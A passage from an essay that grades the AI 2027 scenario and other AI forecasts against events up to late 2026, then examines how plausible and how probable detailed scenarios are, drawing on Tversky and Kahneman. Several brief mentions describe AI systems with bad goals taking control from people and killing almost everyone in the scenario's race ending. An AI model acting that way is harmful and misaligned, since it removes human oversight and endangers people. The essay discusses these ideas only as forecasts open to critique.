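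The pace also implies a new date for superintelligence. In the race ending of AI 2027, it arrives at the end of 2027, 33 months after the scenario appeared. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, those 33 months become 51, which moves the date to mid-2029. The project moved it a further year, to mid-2030, because it expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly from then on.

The accuracy of the team's forecast for how fast METR's coding tasks would lengthen depends on what counts as the prediction. Real progress ran at 0.66 of the pace on the team's published graph, a clear miss, but that graph contained an error. Compared with a typical run of the team's own model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, progress ran at 1.04 times the expected pace, which is almost exactly right.

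The project judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on pace, including AI agents that impressed in demonstrations and bungled ordinary tasks. Some of these were easy to get right, and the team admits that its account of how companies write rules for their models was already true when it published. AI 2027 also put OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind it, but the leading American companies turned out to be within about two months of each other. In a race that close, a vote by one company's committee would settle much less than it does in the scenario. A single figure for pace can't capture this kind of error, because calculating one means assuming that events are following the story.

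Six months later, in August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent.

### Two outside reviews

By April 2026 an independent tracker had followed 53 of the scenario's predictions for about a year. It listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. Counting the first three categories as successes gives 27 out of 53, or 51 per cent. Leaving out the "emerging" and untestable predictions gives 27 out of 31, or 87 per cent. Both figures are correct, but they give very different impressions of the scenario.

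The tracker's most interesting result is that predictions about what AI would be able to do mostly ran late, while those about security and politics often came true early. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to hack, and it gave only about forty organisations access. AI 2027 has OpenBrain keeping a dangerous model to itself in January 2027, about nine months after Anthropic's announcement.

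FutureSearch, whose own estimates for AI 2027 had been more cautious, also looked back after a year. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) lists several parallels with real events. The Mythos parallel is close, but another is much looser. In the story, people sympathetic to AI safety lose their positions in May 2027. In February 2026, the US defence secretary declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because it refused conditions the Pentagon wanted, and a federal judge later blocked the designation. In both cases, officials treat concern about safety as disloyalty, but in the story the government and the leading company are drawing closer together.

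Anyone who searches a long, detailed story for resemblances will find some. FutureSearch acknowledged that a story is hard to evaluate because nobody can measure how many of its details were right. It also noted that China, which has a large part in AI 2027, had done little that outsiders could see. Despite the parallels, the reviewer moved the expected arrival of superhuman coders only one year earlier, from 2032 to 2031.

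### Dates that moved in both directions

AI 2027 moved its forecasts later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The table gives median dates for what it now calls an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
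| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained the first shift in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The length of the METR tasks that AI could complete was growing faster than they had expected, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also thought that an automated coder would need to handle tasks that take a person three years, but he reduced this to one year based on his impression of one model, Claude Opus 4.6. At a steady four months per doubling, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

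In August the team added a method that doesn't depend on task lengths. It starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that they work twice as fast with AI, a speed-up of 2. He assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Two other methods gave similar dates, which the team found encouraging, but it remained very uncertain. Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance that the automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10 per cent chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

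Forecasters who follow the evidence should sometimes move their dates later and sometimes earlier, so the reversals don't count against them. But Kokotajlo's median moved by about two years between January and August, which suggests that no single median deserves much weight.

### METR's weeks inside Anthropic

The largest change came in November. METR had sent staff to Anthropic from August to October to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

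METR's public estimate uses an index that combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving on this index 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain it.

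Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company wanted to avoid helping its competitors. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) observes that, with the public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump, at Mythos, and no general acceleration. The faster trend appears only when the models Anthropic had not released are included. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

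METR took no payment from Anthropic and published awkward details, including that one of its team had declined a job offer from the company. That makes its report more credible than a company's own account, but readers must still take its judgement largely on trust. Bot Mutiny notes that the judgement covers benchmark scores, whose link to wider abilities is uncertain. METR also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

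Better tests may not settle the matter soon. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, another METR study from later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### From a doubling to a date

METR's figures imply that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, since four-fifths of a 0.9 increase is about 0.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this speed-up was five months ahead of AI 2027. The 1.7 figure isn't directly comparable with the scenario's progress multiplier, because it covers all progress and the multiplier covers only better methods. In February the same team had found that the speed-up from AI was behind schedule, citing a METR trial in which experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks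 when they could use AI tools from early 2025.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI improves only the methods, they must advance about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the amount of work, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast to double or triple that rate. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which raises the figure to perhaps ten. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported working about twelve times as fast.

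Lifland and colleagues had not expected anything like this. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was under 4 per cent in Kokotajlo's model, their most aggressive. How wrong that model was depends on where the true figure falls in METR's wide range. If Anthropic's progress is only 1.3 times its old rate, the AI-driven speed-up is about 1.24, and many forecasters would have been right. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose modelling Cotra and others draw on, had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year.

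The team then estimated the arrival date of a "superhuman AI researcher", which it defined as AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
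| Extending the growth in research speed-up per point on the index | July or December 2027 |
| The team's full model, keeping only runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

These dates agree fairly well, but much of the agreement comes from shared data, since most of the methods draw on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures and surveys. The last row has a further problem because it relies only on the runs that match the new evidence, which are a small and extreme part of a model that had just failed. Those runs are a sensible guide if the model missed by chance, but they may not be if it was wrong about how AI research works, and the team could not determine why it missed.

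All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development significantly. In August, Kokotajlo, then the most confident of them, gave this a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. They also give AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of outperforming top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

### Faster research, but towards what?

The economist Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explanation of METR's report that largely endorsed it, but later changed his view. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the report is evidence only about the automation of AI research. Many people who expect superintelligence much later already accept that AI will speed up AI research. They doubt that this will soon lead to superintelligence, because AI that is excellent at writing and testing code may still lack data for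 learning other kinds of work. METR's findings don't address that doubt, so they gave these sceptics no reason to change their minds.

This objection weakens the 35 to 65 per cent forecast, but does much less to weaken the expectation of a superhuman AI researcher. Tadepalli challenges that expectation too, by questioning how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training models, but not in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly had many more ideas would have strong reason to give them more computers to test them. If computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone would have made overall progress about 1.24 times as fast.

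Tadepalli also finds the reported speed-ups implausible. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98 per cent of its researchers before giving up its best models. When OpenAI put a similar choice to its researchers, the typical answer was 40 per cent of headcount, which Tadepalli converts to a speed-up of about 1.3 times. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI asked what people would give up to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, an earlier model that was already useful, so the answers leave out everything GPT-5.2 contributed. The thought experiment is still a good reason to distrust the figure of twelve, since people who recall their most productive week may well report it as typical.

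Progress can also accelerate for reasons other than automated research. Seven months before METR's report, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. METR thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

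Some people who think AI 2027 is broadly right still considered the new forecasts too bold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half and worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Mowshowitz also pointed out that when growth feeds on itself, a small error in how fast it accelerates greatly changes the predicted date.

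Later that month Kokotajlo discussed the question with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives a chance of around 20 per cent that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives over 50 per cent. They disagree mainly about whether better AI could keep improving itself with a roughly fixed supply of computers and data, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be confident that it could. Kokotajlo thinks that once AI does all the research, weaknesses such as needing far more data than people do will disappear fairly quickly.

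Waiting until 2029 will not do much to settle this disagreement. Suppose Kokotajlo's figure is exactly 50 per cent. If no such AI exists by 2029, the result will favour Erdil by only 1.6 to 1, because he gave that outcome 80 per cent and Kokotajlo gave it 50. If it does exist, the result will favour Kokotajlo by 2.5 to 1. Erdil's nearer predictions may be more informative. By the end of 2027 he expects AI that can beat any game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at about human speed, but he doesn't expect full automation until around 2040.

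### Situational Awareness after two years

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. It is more an argument than a story, but it follows a similar path to AI 2027 and influenced many of the same readers. Several people have graded it, and one mid-2026 scorecard covers eight of its main predictions.

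| Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| AI outpaces college graduates at office work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| Computing power and better methods each contribute roughly a threefold gain a year | On track |
| Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars | On track, and ahead of his projections |
| Freely available models fade, and American companies keep a lasting lead | Wrong |
| AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open |
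| The US government starts its own project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| An intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

The one clear failure matters more than its share of the table suggests. Aschenbrenner wanted the American government to guard AI companies' secrets because he thought they would give the country a durable lead. By mid-2026, Chinese companies were giving away models only about three to six months behind the best private ones. The very best models are still private, but a lead of a few months is a weak basis for a strategy that treats those secrets as a lasting national advantage.

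The result also depends on which predictions are graded. Aschenbrenner sketched a scenario with AI revenue running at about $100 billion a year, and a separate evaluation in March 2026 put the most generous figure at about $60 billion. The scorecard's text mentions this miss, but it is not one of the eight verdicts.

### Who gets graded, and on what

The people who grade these works usually have some connection to them. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, and FutureSearch had contributed forecasts to it. The independent tracker was made by a reader whom AI 2027 had impressed. These graders have mostly been candid about misses, but a panel of independent judges like Albright's would better show how much the verdicts depend on the judge.

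Judging only famous scenarios creates a different bias. People grade *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* because they are widely read. People returned to Kokotajlo's 2021 story partly because so much of it came true, while someone whose story had gone wrong by 2023 had little reason to remind anyone of it. Well-known scenarios have therefore probably been right more often than AI scenarios in general. A fair estimate would require a list of scenarios compiled before anyone knew how they would turn out.

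The most radical predictions remain untested. As of December 2026, the schedule in AI 2027 puts the superhuman coder three months away and superintelligence a year away. Good results on revenue, agents and hacking make its authors more credible as observers of the AI industry, but Kahn and Wiener also did well on computing trends, and their success was little guide to when machines would think. METR's estimate is more relevant because it concerns the mechanism behind the jump, but a speed-up of 1.7 is far below the multiplier of 50 that the story reaches by September 2027.

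Some of the newest forecasts may never be properly tested. In August, Lifland and colleagues specified that their dates assume development "as fast as is technically feasible", and in November they called for a pause. If companies or governments slow down and 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, the forecasters can fairly say that their condition was not met, and nobody will be able to show whether the date would have been right.

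## What makes a scenario plausible, and how likely a plausible story can be

Readers of AI 2027 have to decide how seriously to take its later chapters, which events have not yet tested. Most people begin by asking whether the story is plausible. "Plausible" has at least three meanings, and a scenario can be plausible in one sense and not in another.

### Three meanings of "plausible"

A story is internally consistent if its parts don't contradict one another. If a company in a scenario trains the largest AI model in history while a treaty stops it from buying chips, the author needs to explain how it got the computing power. A story is causally possible if each event could follow from the ones before it, given what people, organisations and machines can do. It is probable if we should expect it to happen. A story in which a fair coin lands heads twenty times in a row is consistent and possible,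 but the chance of it happening is about one in a million.

Kahn mainly claimed that his scenarios were possible. Galison lists five advantages that Kahn saw in them in 1962, such as making analysts deal with details and working out how past crises might have ended differently, but better forecasting is not among them. Kahn also used an imagined conversation to show how a chain of events might break. A Soviet general assures Nikita Khrushchev that if they press three hundred buttons, they have a good chance of escaping unharmed. Khrushchev imagines telephoning an officer to order him to fire, and the officer pretending that the line is bad. The general's calculation may be consistent, but the attack depends on officers who may not do as he expects.

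By 1967 Kahn and Wiener were also making a claim about probability, though a weak one. In *Toward the Year 2000* they called their surprise-free projection "less surprising than any other specific possibility". A projection can meet that standard and still be very unlikely, just as a candidate can win a forty-way election with only 5 per cent of the vote.

Millett (2009) reports in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* that Ian Wilson at General Electric, like Wack at Shell, switched from telling a sequence of events to describing a future situation. This probably made internal consistency more important, because a description of the oil market in 2000 has to fit together even if its author doesn't show every step leading to it.

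Kokotajlo and colleagues claim more for AI 2027 than Kahn or Wack did for their scenarios, calling it their "best guess". Eli Lifland said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*50*, 2026) that they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. They tried to choose the answer they thought most likely on the largest questions, such as whether AI systems would have bad goals and how far the government would get involved, but they often had to choose something improbable for the details. Lifland recalled giving the AI systems' particular goals in the story a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent, since any specific guess about those goals was likely to be wrong.

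### The arithmetic of detail

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, so the story will probably go wrong at some step even though each step is likely.

| Chance of each step | Five steps | Ten steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 77 per cent | 60 per cent | 36 per cent |
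| 90 per cent | 59 per cent | 35 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 33 per cent | 11 per cent | 1 per cent |

AI 2027 has far more than twenty steps, and many are much less than 80 per cent likely, so the chance that everything happens exactly as written is practically zero. But the same is true of any equally detailed account of the future, including one that turns out to be correct. Adding a detail can never make a story more probable, although psychologists have found that it often makes a story seem more probable.

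This kind of multiplication is easy to misuse, because the chance of each step has to take the earlier steps into account. If two events each have a 50 per cent chance and are unrelated, the chance of both happening is 25 per cent. If the second happens nine times out of ten when the first does, the chance of both is 45 per cent. Many events in AI 2027 are related in this way. For example, if an American company builds a superhuman coder, the government becomes much more likely to take a close interest in that company.

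In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. He gave Trump a 50 per cent chance at each, or about 2 per cent overall, and Trump won the nomination. That result alone doesn't prove the estimate was bad, but a candidate who survives the first three stages has shown that he is stronger than he looked, so his odds at the fourth should rise. A critic can also make almost any event look impossible by dividing it into enough steps.

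Choosing the most likely event at every step causes a different problem, which Lifland described on AXRP. If each month has a 3 per cent chance of an extraordinary event, the best guess for any single month is that none will happen, so a writer who always follows the best guess produces a story without any. AI 2027 covers the 33 months from its publication to the end of 2027, and at that rate the chance of having no extraordinary events in that time is only 37 per cent. Lifland thought the team should perhaps have included more strange events, but he also saw that each one would have given critics something to attack.

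### Many paths to the same end

A story can be unlikely even when its ending is likely, because other stories may end the same way. If there are thirty routes to an outcome, each with a 2 per cent chance, and no two can happen together, the outcome has a 60 per cent chance. Showing that one of these routes is very unlikely therefore does little to show that the outcome is unlikely.

Lifland uses this reply to defend the race ending of AI 2027, in which AI systems kill almost everyone with biological weapons. He thinks that once people defer to AI systems that have bad goals and run everything, this result is "overdetermined", meaning it would happen one way or another. He doesn't put much weight on the specific weapons.

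If every route to an outcome passes through the same step, the outcome can't be more likely than that step. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that people will hand control to AI systems with bad goals. Imagining more ways for those systems to kill everyone can't raise the chance of that outcome above 20 per cent. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about a step of this kind, whether AI can keep improving itself, and listing more endings doesn't help to settle their disagreement.

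People who expect things to go well can give the same reply, since there are also many ways to avoid a catastrophe. Instead of counting stories, both sides have to estimate the total probability of each group of stories, which is much harder than writing one.

When a certain kind of story is hard to write, that is some evidence, though not very strong, that few such paths exist. The AI 2027 team tried for some time to write a slowdown ending that would still turn out well if making AI safe took much longer than two or three months. Lifland said they had trouble finding a version that seemed realistic. The following year the AI Futures Project did write a long slowdown that ends well, in *Plan A*, but only by assuming an unusually wise American government.

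### Why the title year was not the median

A forecaster's most likely year, or mode, can come well before the median. With the invented figures below, the two are three years apart.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 2028 | 15 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 2029 | 12 per cent | 47 per cent |
| 2030 | 10 per cent | 57 per cent |
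| Later, or never | 43 per cent | – |

The mode is 2027, as long as no later year has a probability above 20 per cent. The median is 2030, because the cumulative probability passes 50 per cent in that year. A forecaster with these beliefs can call 2027 the most likely year for the event and also give the event an 80 per cent chance of not happening that year.

The mode also depends on how one divides up time. If 40 of the remaining 43 percentage points fall between 2031 and 2039, the 2030s total 50 per cent and the 2020s 47, so the most likely decade is the 2030s even though the most likely year is in the 2020s.

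AI 2027 took its date from Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence, which was 2027 when work on the scenario began in early 2024. His median moved to 2028 two months before publication, and Lifland's was 2031. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander explained that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". Lifland also said that moving the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work.

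Setting a story in the most likely year is defensible, since a story has to happen at some particular time. But most AI forecasts have a long tail of late dates, which usually puts the mode before the median. A writer who always chooses the most likely year will therefore tend to describe an arrival earlier than he expects.

The choice caused trouble in January 2026, when the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other newspapers reported that the authors had pushed back their prediction. The AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the newspapers had compared the old mode with new medians. Some also took the default date on the project's website for Kokotajlo's view, although it came from Lifland's assumptions. Kokotajlo's median was by then December 2030, which is about three and a half years after the middle of 2027, but his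 own median had moved by only about two and a half years. The project accepted part of the blame because it had not given the old medians or the new mode much prominence. Most people will probably read a year in a title as a prediction, regardless of any footnotes.

### Should scenarios come with probabilities?

Scenario planners have argued since the 1970s about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. Wilson's team at General Electric gave rough odds for four futures of the American consumer market, but he abandoned the practice after joining SRI. Wack rejected it from the start, and a colleague remembered him calling probability analysis "an enemy to thinking".

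Planners who agree with Wack fear that managers who see a 60 per cent label on one scenario will prepare for that one and forget the rest, even though an unlikely scenario may be the most dangerous. They also think that numbers imply a precision nobody has. In their experience, teams can usually agree on which scenarios are plausible but seldom on the odds. They usually advise treating all the scenarios as equally likely. Taken literally, this also assigns probabilities. Four scenarios would each get a 25 per cent chance, leaving none for the futures that nobody wrote down.

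Millett, who had worked on more than a hundred scenario projects, most of which used probabilities, replies that managers never treat scenarios equally anyway. They prefer the ones they find most interesting, which tend to match the company's habits and hopes. Assigning probabilities forces them to consider likely futures they dislike and to explain their reasoning.

At the Battelle research institute, he and his colleagues listed up to 24 factors, such as prices or regulations, and gave each one two to four possible outcomes with starting probabilities. Experts then judged how much each outcome would raise or lower the chances of the others, and a computer program used these judgements to adjust the probabilities until each outcome either happened or didn't. The program grouped the results into scenarios and counted how often each came up. The method developed from work by Theodore Gordon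 and Olaf Helmer, two of Kahn's colleagues at RAND, so the practice of putting odds on scenarios also has roots there.

The Battelle method has one clear advantage over simple multiplication, because it accounts for how events affect each other. But its inputs are still expert guesses, and Millett supports the method with his experience as a consultant, not with a record of how often the scenarios it rated most likely came true. He concludes that companies should use probabilities if these suit their culture. That advice may help a consultant keep clients, but probabilities can suit a company's culture without being accurate.

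Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, take a position between the two camps. They see value in what the sociologist Lee Clarke calls "possibilistic" thinking, which focuses on how bad an event would be instead of how likely it is, partly because officials tend to treat small probabilities as zero. American agencies had warnings before September 2001 that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, but thought such a plot highly unlikely. Earlier that year, an exercise about a smallpox attack, called Dark Winter, had shown that hospitals couldn't cope with a sudden rush of patients, which was useful to know whatever the odds of an attack.

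But people form an opinion about likelihood even if nobody gives them a number, and Montgomery and Nelson warn that they may fix on one scenario anyway. Their best example is from Kahn's own circle at RAND, where 90 per cent of nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, which was very unlikely, according to research by Nancy Kanwisher that they cite. Preparing for such an attack meant keeping nuclear weapons ready to launch at short notice, which made an accidental war more likely. The analysts may have had a good reason, since forces that can survive a surprise attack can survive most other attacks too. But an official who saw only the scenarios could easily have concluded that a war would probably begin this way.

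Granger Morgan and David Keith criticized energy scenarios more harshly in 2008. They argued that detailed storylines without probabilities make people underestimate how widely the future could vary, because a vivid path to one outcome makes it harder to imagine others. Climate researchers had relied heavily on such storylines. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published forty emissions scenarios without giving any of them a probability. Anyone planning a sea wall then had to guess the odds, usually with less knowledge than the people who wrote the scenarios.

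Stated probabilities can be worthless too. Montgomery and Nelson quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who once gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would match human abilities between 2005 and 2025. He later called this "complete gibberish" and wondered where he had got the numbers. But he could see how badly he had reasoned partly because he had written the numbers down, and Muehlhauser could judge Kahn and Wiener's confidence only because they had made a similar mistake.

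AI 2027 illustrates both sides of the argument. Inference magazine's *Review: AI 2027* notes the wide ranges in the scenario's supplements. Lifland's 80 per cent interval for how long it would take to develop one of the abilities needed for a superhuman coder ran from two weeks to 18 months. His interval for making such a system fast and cheap enough ran from one month to four years. The story has to use a single date, so its readers don't see these ranges. The reviewer also disputed one author's description of the scenario as "conservative", arguing that a superhuman coder could arrive at any time between 2027 and 2035. The published ranges at least made it possible to say exactly where the reviewer and the forecasters disagreed.

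The planners are right that a probability for an entire detailed story is not much use, because it will always be tiny. Rough odds for broad groups of stories, such as those in which AI progress stalls before 2030, would be more useful. The Centre for Future Generations could have given such odds for its "Plateau" and "Take-off" scenarios to show readers how seriously the experts took each one.

### "It sounds like science fiction"

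Many people reject scenarios like AI 2027 because they sound like science fiction, without considering how probable they are. Kokotajlo has argued that sounding like science fiction is no evidence against a forecast.

In H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, aircraft drop "atomic bombs" on cities. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, and the following year he worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might release energy. Wells got the details wrong, since his bombs go on exploding for days, but dismissing the idea because it came from a novel would have been a much bigger mistake. But Wells also wrote about an invasion from Mars, which never happened. People remember the stories that came true, so a few famous successes can't show how often such stories are right.

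Whether sounding like science fiction is evidence about a forecast depends on how often true and false forecasts sound that way. Suppose that half of the radical forecasts that come true sound like science fiction in advance, and so do 80 per cent of those that fail. A forecast that otherwise had an even chance of coming true would then have about a 38 per cent chance if it sounded like science fiction. These figures are invented, and the list in *The Year 2000* shows why real ones would be hard to find. Its worst forecasts included human hibernation, a staple of space stories, but satellite broadcasting was among its best. Arthur C. Clarke, who later became a science fiction writer, had proposed relaying radio by satellite in 1945.

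Kokotajlo's claim is probably a little too strong if taken literally, but it is sound advice for someone who has already studied the argument. A reader who knows why the authors expect AI to speed up AI research can judge those reasons directly, and gains little by also considering how strange the conclusion is.

It makes more sense to ask whether an idea came from fiction. According to Montgomery and Nelson, President Clinton increased spending on biodefence after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible premise. Reagan asked about the security of the American nuclear command system after watching *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer, but in his case military advisers reported that the danger was real. Kahn, quoted in Prospect, thought that too little imagination had usually done more harm than too much.

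Montgomery and Nelson propose a stricter test, a "minimal rewrite of the future", in which scenario writers avoid large breaks in technological trends and keep to what existing organisations could do. They would leave out, for example, an imminent "singularity", the point at which AI progress runs away from human control. The rule would remove a lot of nonsense, but in 2020, when they proposed it, it might also have excluded an AI model as good at finding software flaws as Claude Mythos Preview. In early 1938, before anyone had discovered nuclear fission, it would have excluded the atomic bomb.

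## How stories distort judgements of probability

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) studied why an added detail can make a story seem more probable. People commit what they called the conjunction fallacy when they judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. They tested more than 3,000 people, including some professional forecasters, on dozens of problems.

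### Forecasters in Istanbul

In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul answered questions about the following year. Most were professional analysts from industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because any future with both events includes the suspension. Yet the second group's average estimate was more than three times as high.

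Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern when they asked 245 Canadian students about a deadly flood, and again with a pair of questions about oil.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome with its cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete break in US–Soviet relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| A North American flood that drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
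| A 30 per cent fall in US oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

These averages are geometric means, calculated by multiplying all n estimates together and taking the nth root. This keeps a few very high answers from dominating the average.

The Polish result is a little weaker than the ratio suggests. People answered on a nine-point scale that began with "less than .01%", 0.1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, so the added clause raised the typical answer by about one option. Tversky and Kahneman also wrote their problems to provoke the error, and they warned that the results don't measure how common it is. But the people in Istanbul were about as well prepared as any audience a scenario writer could hope for, and one added clause still misled them.

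No forecaster saw both versions, so none contradicted himself. Readers of scenarios also have no comparison, because they don't see the ending separately from the story. People often go wrong even when they can compare. In the best-known problem, students read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They were asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and 85 per cent of the 142 students chose the second.

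### How a cause makes its effect look likelier

Linda's description fits a feminist better than a bank teller, and people seem to judge probability by that resemblance. In the Poland example, the added event supplies a cause for the other. People find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to occur.

If an invasion has a 1 per cent chance and would lead to a break in relations 30 per cent of the time, the chance of both is 0.3 per cent. A forecaster who thinks first of the 30 per cent must lower that figure a great deal and may not lower it enough. Tversky and Kahneman thought the higher figure acts as an anchor, pulling the final answer towards it. They did not think people deliberately answered the wrong question.

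They tested whether the causal link mattered with a question about Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey. Of 115 students, 58 per cent thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. Another version paired Mr F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated man, Mr G., who might be over 55. The probability of each fact was unchanged, but Mr G.'s age could not help explain Mr F.'s heart attack, and the error rate fell to 29 per cent.

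A motive can have the same effect. Students read about a secretive importer under police investigation and ranked the possible findings by probability. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23 per cent ranked it above the possibility that he was a drug addict. When the finding added that he killed the employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50 per cent ranked it higher, although he could have killed the man for other reasons. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive raises the judged probability most when it explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself and hasn't already occurred to the reader. They suspected that the oil effect was smaller than the Polish one because people who hear of a large fall in oil consumption already think of higher prices.

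Details that don't fit together have the opposite effect. People rarely committed the fallacy when asked whether Bill, a dull accountant type, was both bored by music and a jazz player. One event that seems out of character can therefore weaken a scenario's storytelling bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more probable because a coherent story leads to it.

### Why scenarios are poor measuring instruments

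Tversky and Kahneman argued against using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities, partly because of the conjunction fallacy. A lawyer who guesses at a motive makes the case more coherent but less likely to be true in every detail. A political analyst does the same to a forecast by adding plausible causes and typical consequences.

The other reason is that people tend to overestimate the probability of an outcome that requires a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, and to underestimate the probability of one that can happen in many individually unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure.

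This second bias probably affects readers of Kahn and of AI 2027 in opposite directions. Nuclear deterrence succeeds only if warning systems work and frightened leaders act sensibly in every crisis, while a war could start in many improbable ways. Someone who imagines deterrence working will probably underrate the danger, so Kahn was right to make readers look at unlikely ways a war could start. In AI 2027, a series of likely steps leads to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Most of the alternatives would make dull stories, such as a disappointing training run, a shortage of chips or slow experiments. A reader may reject each one as unlikely without adding up their probabilities, and so overrate the chance of superintelligence by that date.

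Tversky and Kahneman still thought scenarios were useful because they can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set limits on its probability. For instance, a forecaster who, after careful thought, still gives a 0.47 per cent chance to both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations must give at least that chance to a break for any reason.

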